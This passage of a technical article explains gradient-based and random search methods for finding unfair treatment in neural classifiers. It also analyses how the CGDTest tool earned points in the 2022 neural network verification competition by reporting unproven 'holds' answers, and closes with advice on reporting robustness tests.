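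6. Clip each feature to its legal range and return to line 2, for at most ten rounds.

Line 5 is a sign step with a mask. Both records receive the same change, so they still differ only in protected attributes.

The local phase then makes up to 1,000 small changes around each saved record. To keep the two decisions unchanged, it favors features with shallow slopes. For each feature, it adds the absolute slopes at x and x′. It then picks a feature with probability inversely proportional to that sum and moves it one unit up or down at random.

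Clipping keeps values legal but not necessarily close to the original. In the extended paper's example from census data, the global step raised weekly working hours from 40 to 41, as intended. The native country code was 100, meaning "missing". Subtracting one gave 99, which clipping changed to 39, the last country on the list. A one-unit step makes sense for hours but not for country codes, because neighbouring codes may have nothing in common.

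### One pair by hand

Consider an invented loan model that approves an applicant if this score is positive:

0.5 × education + 0.3 × years in job ± 0.2 × children − 3,

with a plus sign for men and a minus sign for women. The starting record has education level 3, two years in the job and one child, and we assume that "refuse" is the correct label.

| Record | Education | Years | Children | Man's score | Woman's score |
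|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| After the global step | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Local change: one more child | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Local change: one child fewer | 4 | 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The model refuses both versions of the starting record, so raising the loss means raising the score. Education and years have positive slopes for both versions, so ADF raises each by one. The slope for children is positive for the man and negative for the woman, so ADF doesn't change it. After the step, the model approves the man and refuses the woman.

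The local phase next chooses which attribute to change, picking the number of children with a probability of 48%, years with 32% and education with 19%. Adding another child keeps the two decisions different. Removing the existing child makes the scores equal, so the pair no longer counts.

The example also shows a weakness in the sign rule. Only the children feature makes the two scores differ, but the global phase never changes it because the signs of its two slopes always differ. If the search starts from a childless applicant, the man and woman get identical scores however far it raises education and years. Moving features whose signs agree only moves both scores towards the boundary here, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it can widen the gap between the outputs.

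Their version for text, which tests classifiers that detect toxic comments, does nearly the reverse. The protected attribute is a word for an ethnic group, a religion or a country, and one variant changes the unprotected word for which the two gradients differ most. In the global phase, this variant found 22% more discriminatory texts on average than an ordinary attack that did not use the partner.

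### What ADF found

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with AEQUITAS, which doesn't use gradients. AEQUITAS also searches around discriminatory records, but it learns one set of feature probabilities and applies it to every record. The tests used six-layer networks trained on three standard datasets: census records with income as the label, German credit assessments, and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. Each search could try about a million records, and fewer on the small German credit dataset.

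The last two columns show how often a randomly drawn record was discriminatory, before and after retraining the network with 5% of the records ADF found.

| Data and protected attribute | Found by AEQUITAS | Found by ADF | Random records, before | Random records, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 10.88% | 2.26% |
| Census, race | 4,737 | 139,179 | 9.75% | 6.15% |
| Census, gender | 2,930 | 47,644 | 3.14% | 1.65% |
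| Bank, age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 4.60% | 1.19% |
| Credit, age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 27.93% | 12.05% |
| Credit, gender | 4,996 | 73,497 | 7.68% | 3.93% |

ADF took 59 to 107 seconds to find 1,000 discriminatory records, compared with 129 to 191 for AEQUITAS. A third method, which approximates the network with a decision tree and then uses a constraint solver, took 322 to 2,128 seconds.

The large counts are a poor measure of how many people a model would treat unfairly. For gender in the census data, the global phase succeeded from only 334 of 1,000 starting records, and nearly all of the 47,644 records are close neighbours of those 334. The percentages for random records better measure how common the problem is, though some records with randomly drawn features describe people who couldn't exist.

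### EIDIG and the searches that followed

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, kept ADF's two phases and made them faster. Their method, EIDIG, makes three changes:

- It uses the gradient of the model's output instead of the loss, which saves part of the backpropagation. The loss gradient is −1/p times the gradient of the label's probability p, so for the same label the two always give the same search direction once the sign is reversed.
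- In the global phase, it adds half of the accumulated gradient from earlier rounds to each new one, a form of momentum like CAPGD's.
- In the local phase, it updates the feature probabilities only every few steps, since they hardly change between neighbouring records.

EIDIG found 19% more discriminatory records than the best earlier method, with a speed-up of 121%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, repeated the comparison on seven datasets and confirmed that EIDIG was faster, but found no statistically significant difference in the number of records. Their own method replaces the gradient with an estimate from the model's outputs and found about as many records as EIDIG. The estimate worked well with a one-unit change to each feature, a step size that suits data made up mostly of category codes.

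Quan and colleagues dropped the gradient altogether. Their method, GRFT, uses a genetic algorithm in the global phase, favouring records whose output changes most when the protected attributes change. The local phase is a random search. Across 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, GRFT found an average of 358,843 discriminatory records in 68 seconds, while EIDIG found 145,420 in 11,457 seconds. Quan and colleagues write that GRFT performed best in every combination, but their results show that EIDIG performed better for age in the bank data and for age and race together in the census data.

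A smaller experiment shows that random search's advantage comes from speed. With GRFT's global phase and 100 local tries per record, random local search found 13,079 discriminatory records in 1.8 seconds. EIDIG's local search found 23,039 from the same kind of start, but took 706 seconds. The gradient made each try more productive, but random search found far more records per second. Part of this speed comes from running many records through the network at once, which Quan and colleagues say is difficult for the gradient methods. The networks are small, with a few dozen features at most, so the result may not carry over to images or text.

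The choice of search method matters more for fairer models. One way to make a network fairer is to copy each training record, changing the protected attribute but keeping the label. On networks trained this way, ADF found an average of 979 discriminatory records, EIDIG 840 and GRFT 7,217. A tester who used only ADF or EIDIG would have overestimated the benefit of retraining.

Other recent tools combine the search for unfair pairs with proof that none exist. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which uses constraints to guide how it explores the paths through a network. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses a mixed-integer solver. It found more discriminatory records in less time than the verifier Fairify in over 80% of cases, and certified two networks as free of unfair pairs. *FairLint-DL* (2026) runs white-box fairness tests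 in the programmer's code editor.

### Correlated features and unlikely people

All of these tests can miss discrimination through other features. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls it too permissive to treat people as similar only when their non-sensitive features match, because a zip code can be closely correlated with ethnicity. A lender could delete ethnicity from its data and refuse everyone from certain zip codes. Its model would pass every test that changes only ethnicity, because ethnicity is not one of its inputs.

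Changing one attribute can also produce a record that describes an unlikely person. For example, changing a married man's gender but leaving his relationship status as "husband" makes the record inconsistent. The search then changes other features without checking whether they fit together. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that white-box methods often fail to generate natural examples.

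If changing only the gender in a record changes the decision, the model uses gender, even if the record is unrealistic. But an unrealistic record doesn't show whether this would ever happen to a real applicant. *Latent Imitator* (2023) therefore searches the internal space of a generative model that has learned what real records look like. In Quan and colleagues' tests on ordinary networks, it found an average of 11,849 discriminatory records, compared with 140,958 for ADF. On the networks trained with changed copies, it found 1,425, more than ADF's 979.

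Du and Chen address the correlations by estimating a causal graph from the training data and finding the feature with the strongest causal link to the protected one. The two inputs in a pair may then differ in both features. For age, the second feature might be marital status, since young people are more often single. This improved existing search methods in 1,209 of 1,296 cases. Part of the gain may come from the looser definition, which accepts pairs that the strict one excludes. A difference in marital status might also be a legitimate reason for a different decision.

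Counterfactual fairness, a more ambitious test, compares a person with the counterfactual version of that person who belongs to another group. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) defines it as requiring the same prediction for both. A causal model determines what else would change along with group membership. This deals with both objections in principle, but the result depends on how accurate the causal model is.

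### Learning the distance from data

Another option is to learn the distance d from data. Nagisetty and colleagues report that Yurochkin and colleagues (2019) treated individual fairness as robustness to changes in sensitive inputs and trained models to have it. Maity and colleagues (2021) then used a gradient search to find people whom a model treats unfairly.

The distance comes from logistic regression models that predict the protected attributes from the data. Their weights define directions in which the groups tend to differ, called the sensitive subspace. The distance ignores any difference along those directions:

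d²(x, x′) = ⟨x − x′, P(x − x′)⟩,

where P removes the part of x − x′ that lies in the sensitive subspace, and the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries.

For example, suppose two numbers describe an applicant's neighbourhood and predict ethnicity along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Two applicants who differ by (3, 4) have a distance of zero, because their whole difference lies along that direction. Two applicants who differ by (1, 0) have a distance of 0.8. A model that approves one applicant in the first pair and refuses the other violates the condition, even if it never receives their ethnicity.

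A difference of (300, 400) also counts as zero under the learned distance, so the search needs separate limits to avoid generating impossible neighbourhoods. If a feature predicts both ethnicity and the risk of default, the distance may also ignore a difference that matters to the lender.

CGDTest adopts this distance as a condition. The constraint loss is

η · [same label] + max(d²(x, x′) − δ, 0),

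where η is a positive constant and δ is the largest squared distance allowed. The bracket works as it does in CGDTest's formula for adversarial examples. A tester would have to fix x at a real record, because the published algorithm searches for only one input.

The appendix gives the distance as ‖(I − Π)x − x′‖², where Π is the projection onto the sensitive subspace and I leaves a vector unchanged. This applies I − Π to x but not to x′, so in the neighbourhood example a record at (3, 4) would be at a distance of 5 from itself. Brackets around x − x′ are probably missing, since the main text applies I − Π to the whole difference.

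Nagisetty and colleagues state that CGDTest can construct inputs for tabular data, and their appendix lists fairness among five conditions used in their experiments. But they report results for only the other four conditions, and no experiment on a tabular dataset. Their paper therefore doesn't show whether CGD would find unfair pairs as well as ADF, or as quickly as GRFT's random search.

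## What a found input and a failed search show

A tester can check a counterexample without trusting the search that found it. They can run the model on the saved input to see whether the prediction is wrong, and do a few calculations to see whether the input stays within the budget and meets the side constraints. A failed search gives the tester nothing comparable to check. There may be no counterexample, or the search may have stopped at a local minimum, as CGD did in the example where its two gradients cancelled.

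A search for counterexamples can minimize a loss that is zero exactly when an input is a counterexample. The lowest loss it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. That proof requires a lower bound above zero, which gradient descent on a neural network doesn't supply. In 2022, CGDTest entered a competition that rewarded both counterexamples and proofs that none exist, and its results show what happens when a tool treats a failed search as a proof.

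### How the competition scores an answer

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules for that year. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that the property holds or for giving a valid counterexample, and loses 100 points for a wrong answer. The fastest tool on each case gets 2 bonus points, and the second fastest gets 1.

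Related cases form a benchmark. The organisers express each tool's points on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, count a negative total as zero, and add up each tool's percentages across benchmarks.

Nobody knows the right answer to most cases in advance. When two tools disagree, "holds" counts as correct unless the tool that reports a violation produces a valid counterexample. A "holds" answer that nobody refutes therefore earns 10 points whether or not the tool has proved it. In one case with a large image network, CGDTest was the only tool to answer, and the organisers recorded its "holds" as the result.

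The rule can also penalize a tool that is right. On a network that predicts when aircraft parts will wear out, the verifier α,β-CROWN correctly reported a violation but lost 100 points because it failed to save the counterexample to disk. CGDTest had returned "holds" for the same case. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the missing input after the scoring, which confirmed the violation but didn't change the scores.

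### How CGDTest came to answer "holds"

CGDTest can't prove a property, so one would expect it to earn points only where a violation exists. Guanting Pan explains in the 2023 project report why it didn't work that way. The competition had no category for tools that only search, so the team added an "estimate", which turned the lowest loss found into one of three answers:

- If the loss is zero, CGDTest reports a violation.
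- If the loss is above zero but below a threshold, it answers "unknown".
- If the loss is above the threshold, it reports that the property holds.

The team set a different threshold for each benchmark. Some adjustment like this is unavoidable because the size of the loss depends on the units, as it did for the loan record.

The third rule has no logical basis. In the example with the cancelling gradients, the search stops with a constraint loss of 0.17, so with a threshold of 0.1, CGDTest would report that no solution exists even though an interval of solutions lies nearby. Pan acknowledges that the estimate can produce wrong answers. The version that Nagisetty and colleagues describe instead returns "incomplete", which implies nothing about the model.

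### What the record shows

CGDTest finished fifth with 408.4 points. It found 101 counterexamples, while VeriNet found 228, the most of any tool. CGDTest also gave 304 "holds" answers that counted as correct, and 41 incorrect results. The other ten tools had seven penalties in total. Müller and colleagues single out CGDTest for often reporting that a property held when other tools could find counterexamples.

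A selection of benchmarks shows how little its score had to do with finding violations:

| Benchmark | Most counterexamples by another tool | CGDTest's counterexamples | CGDTest's "holds" answers counted as correct | CGDTest's penalties | CGDTest's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear of aircraft parts | 45 | 42 | 1 | 15 | 0% |
| Small control networks | 103 | 24 | 10 | 3 | 2.8% |
| MNIST | 18 | 3 | 66 | 5 | 25.0% |
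| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 3 | 0 | 95 | 3 | 89.2% |
| cifar-biasfield | 1 | 0 | 71 | 1 | 99.3% |
| VGGNet16 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The small control networks, which have at most eight inputs and 512 neurons, give the clearest evidence about failed searches. CGDTest missed 79 of their 103 violations, while six other tools found them all. On VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, CGDTest found two counterexamples and the other four tools with a score found one each. This fits its developers' claim that the method scales to large networks, but two cases are too few to establish it.

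The cifar-biasfield benchmark tests whether smooth changes in brightness across a CIFAR-10 image can change the label a network gives it. Extra layers in front of the network apply these changes, so a tool searches over 16 numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values. CGDTest reported "holds" 71 times without penalty, found no violations and received one penalty. It scored 731 points, just behind α,β-CROWN's 736.

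A program that printed "holds" for every case without examining the network would have had the same 71 correct answers and one wrong answer as CGDTest. With the full speed bonus, it would have scored 71 × 12 − 100 = 752 points, enough to win the benchmark. Most of CGDTest's answers were true because nearly every property in the benchmark holds. α,β-CROWN proved 69 of the properties, but CGDTest's search provided no evidence that they hold. VERAPAK, which searched a grid of points, had the same counts as CGDTest.

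The benchmark with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet favoured this strategy even more. Its designers had removed every image on which a 100-step PGD attack with 20 random restarts succeeded, so violations were rare and hard to find. CGDTest took between about 32 and 38 seconds on each of the first two dozen cases, while the verifier MN-BaB took between 20 and 138 seconds. Such regular times suggest that CGDTest ran a search of fixed length and then answered "holds".

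If CGDTest had reported only its counterexamples, it would have scored roughly 150 to 185 points, depending on speed bonuses, and placed ninth. The drop would have been larger without the aircraft benchmark, where its 42 counterexamples would have earned more than half as many points as the best tool got. In the actual scoring, 15 wrong answers on that benchmark cancelled all the points from those counterexamples.

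At least five of CGDTest's 41 errors were probably reported violations without a valid counterexample, rather than false "holds" answers. It received two penalties on a benchmark of networks for database systems, where no tool found a violation, and seven on another benchmark, where the other tools found at most four different violations between them. Pan mentions fixing bugs in the program that converts competition networks into CGDTest's format. A conversion error is one way an input could fool the converted network but not the original, so a counterexample has to be checked by running the original model.

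### When guessing pays

Under the 2022 rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 100, so a tool that answers "holds" after a failed search gains on average if fewer than one in 11 such answers is wrong. By 2025, the organisers had raised the penalty to 150 points and dropped the speed bonus, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). With that penalty, the tool gains on average only if fewer than one in 16 such answers is wrong.

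Even a good search can lose points if the tool answers "holds" whenever the search finds no violation. Suppose half of 100 cases contain a violation and the search finds 90% of those violations. It finds nothing in the 50 cases where the property holds and in five where it doesn't, so one in 11 of the tool's "holds" answers is wrong. Those answers would break even under the 2022 scoring and lose points under the 2025 scoring. On the small control networks, CGDTest found only 23% of the violations.

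Raising the penalty to 150 points per error, with everything else unchanged, would lower CGDTest's 2022 score to about 355, below the 399 of PeregriNN, the tool it narrowly beat. The drop is limited because a benchmark can't score below zero, and 28 of the 41 errors came on four benchmarks where CGDTest already scored zero. The penalty also applies only if someone finds a counterexample, so false answers on the hardest cases are the least likely to be penalized.

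### Combining attack and proof

A verifier works from the other side, by computing a lower bound. Suppose x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the correct class leads the other class by

m(x) = 0.5 + 2·ReLU(x) − x.

A search would find no value of m below 0.5, but that doesn't prove that none exists. Bounding each term separately shows only that m is at least −0.5, since the ReLU term is at least 0 and −x is at least −1. This bound is too loose to settle the question because it combines a ReLU value from one input with an x from another. Splitting the range at zero avoids this. If x is negative, the unit outputs zero and m = 0.5 − x. If x is zero or more, m = 0.5 + x. Both are at least 0.5, so the correct class always has the highest score.

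This procedure is called branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on combining it with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2022 and 2025, works this way. In the 2025 main track, it proved 1,493 properties and found 1,082 counterexamples, with no incorrect results.

Several verifiers also search for counterexamples directly, so that they don't try to prove something false. VeriNet's 2022 version included a gradient-based local search. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs a fixed number of simulations. If they reveal no violation, it computes a loose bound on the outputs, then a tighter one, and finally an exact set where possible, stopping when it has a proof or runs out of time. CGDTest, by contrast, treated a failed search as its final result.

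Together, the two methods bound a model's true robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers reported that its smallest network classified 51.61% of unaltered images correctly. With a max-norm budget of 1/255, PGD left 37.92% correct, and a fast bounding method proved that 20.14% were safe from every change within the budget. The true figure therefore lies between 20.14% and 37.92%. A stronger attack could lower the upper limit, and a tighter verifier could raise the lower one.

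### Sound and unsound answers in 2025

A tool is sound if it never answers "holds" when a counterexample exists. The 2025 competition again included an openly unsound tool, SobolBox, whose developer describes its "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs, improves the most extreme results with L-BFGS-B, and treats the range of outputs it has found as the full range. On a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, half of them with a violation, it found ten violations and gave 33 wrong answers. It finished last of seven.

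Tools that attempt proofs can also be wrong, because of bugs or rounding errors. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for such errors with 50 cases, each built to contain a violation that PGD is unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50, though its team designed the benchmark. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and wrongly returned "holds" for 12. CORA, which came fourth, found none and wrongly returned "holds" for 18.

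Those 30 "holds" answers still earned points under the main scoring. Kaulen and colleagues had found that the same counterexample can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. If the wrong class leads by less than a millionth on one machine, rounding can reverse the result on another, and the counterexample then fails the check. So they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 0.000001.

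The tolerance raised SobolBox's count of incorrect results from 55 to 437, mostly on a benchmark of 1,080 cases with sentence classifiers. Under the strict rule, α,β-CROWN got credit there for 647 violations and SobolBox for 795 "holds" answers. These total 1,442, so both tools must have earned points for opposite answers on at least 362 cases. The tolerance changed NNV's result on CIFAR-100 even more. NNV answered "holds" for 190 of 200 cases and placed first under the strict rule, but with the tolerance, 19 penalties reduced its score to zero. The designers had deliberately kept about 18% of cases with known adversarial examples, so the result with the tolerance is much closer to the truth.

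A tester can avoid most of these disputes by requiring the wrong class to score higher by a clear margin and by rerunning the saved input on the system that will use the model. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs for "holds" answers. Another program could then check a proof without relying on the tool that produced it, as is already possible with counterexamples.

### One set of ten cases, four metrics

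Most methods for constrained inputs only search, so researchers compare them by how often and how quickly they succeed. The ranking can depend on whether invalid inputs count as successes. Suppose two tools attack the same ten loan records, all of which the model classifies correctly, with a limit of 60 seconds per record. Tool A ignores the relations between features and finds misclassified versions of eight records in one second each, but only three are valid. Tool B enforces the relations and finds misclassified versions of six records in 20 seconds each, and all six are valid.

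The share of valid inputs is thus 37.5% for A and 100% for B. The other three metrics depend on whether invalid inputs count as successes:

| Metric | A, all successes | B, all successes | A, valid only | B, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 80% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | 20% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| PAR2 (seconds) | 248 | 600 | 843 | 600 |

A is the stronger attack on all three metrics if every misclassified record counts, but B is if only valid ones count. The same model also looks much more robust under A's valid attacks than under B's.

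Attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% here only because the model classified all ten records correctly before the attack. If the test set had included two more records, both misclassified before the attack, B's success rate on the ten attackable records would still be 60%, but robust accuracy would be four out of 12, or 33%. The share of valid inputs is informative only together with the success rate, since a tool that finds only one input, a valid one, also scores 100%.

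PAR2 combines speed and success in one score, so it can hide both. With the same limit, a tool that solves six cases in one second each scores 486, while one that solves seven in 59 seconds each scores 773. PAR2 also doesn't penalise wrong answers. Nagisetty and colleagues count a case as solved if the tool reports either a violation or that the property holds. A program that printed "holds" after one second for each of these ten records would score 10, far better than either tool, unless someone checked its answers. The competition's 2022 rules used points and penalties, although Pan calls PAR2 the competition's metric.

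The tools' results are more useful for judging the model when combined. If B missed one of A's three valid records, the model has failed on seven records, so its robust accuracy is at most 30%. If a sound verifier then proves two of the remaining three safe, robust accuracy is at least 20%, and one record is undecided.

### What a report of a constrained test must state

These comparisons are possible only if the tester publishes enough detail. A reader needs five things:

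- The budget and its norm, measured on the final input, after any rounding or repair. Two different budgets for one experiment, as in CGDTest's image tests, leave its difficulty unclear.
- The side constraints, written precisely enough for another team to program them, with any tolerance. A condition such as "minimal local distortion" needs a number.
- The validity check, including who or what carried it out and how many inputs failed. Compliance with rules mined from data is weaker evidence than a working phishing page or a label that people have confirmed.
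- The search effort, including steps, restarts and time limits, and whether a longer search changed the result. A longer search erased the apparent robustness of one botnet detector.
- The baseline, meaning the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs and the success of a simpler search, such as FGSM or random changes, under the same constraints.

"Robust" and "no counterexample found" are different claims, so the wording of the result matters too. If the budget in the invented example were 0.1 in the max norm, an accurate summary for tool B would read, "Within a max-norm budget of 0.1 and 60 seconds per record, the search found valid counterexamples for six of ten correctly classified loans; the other four are undecided."
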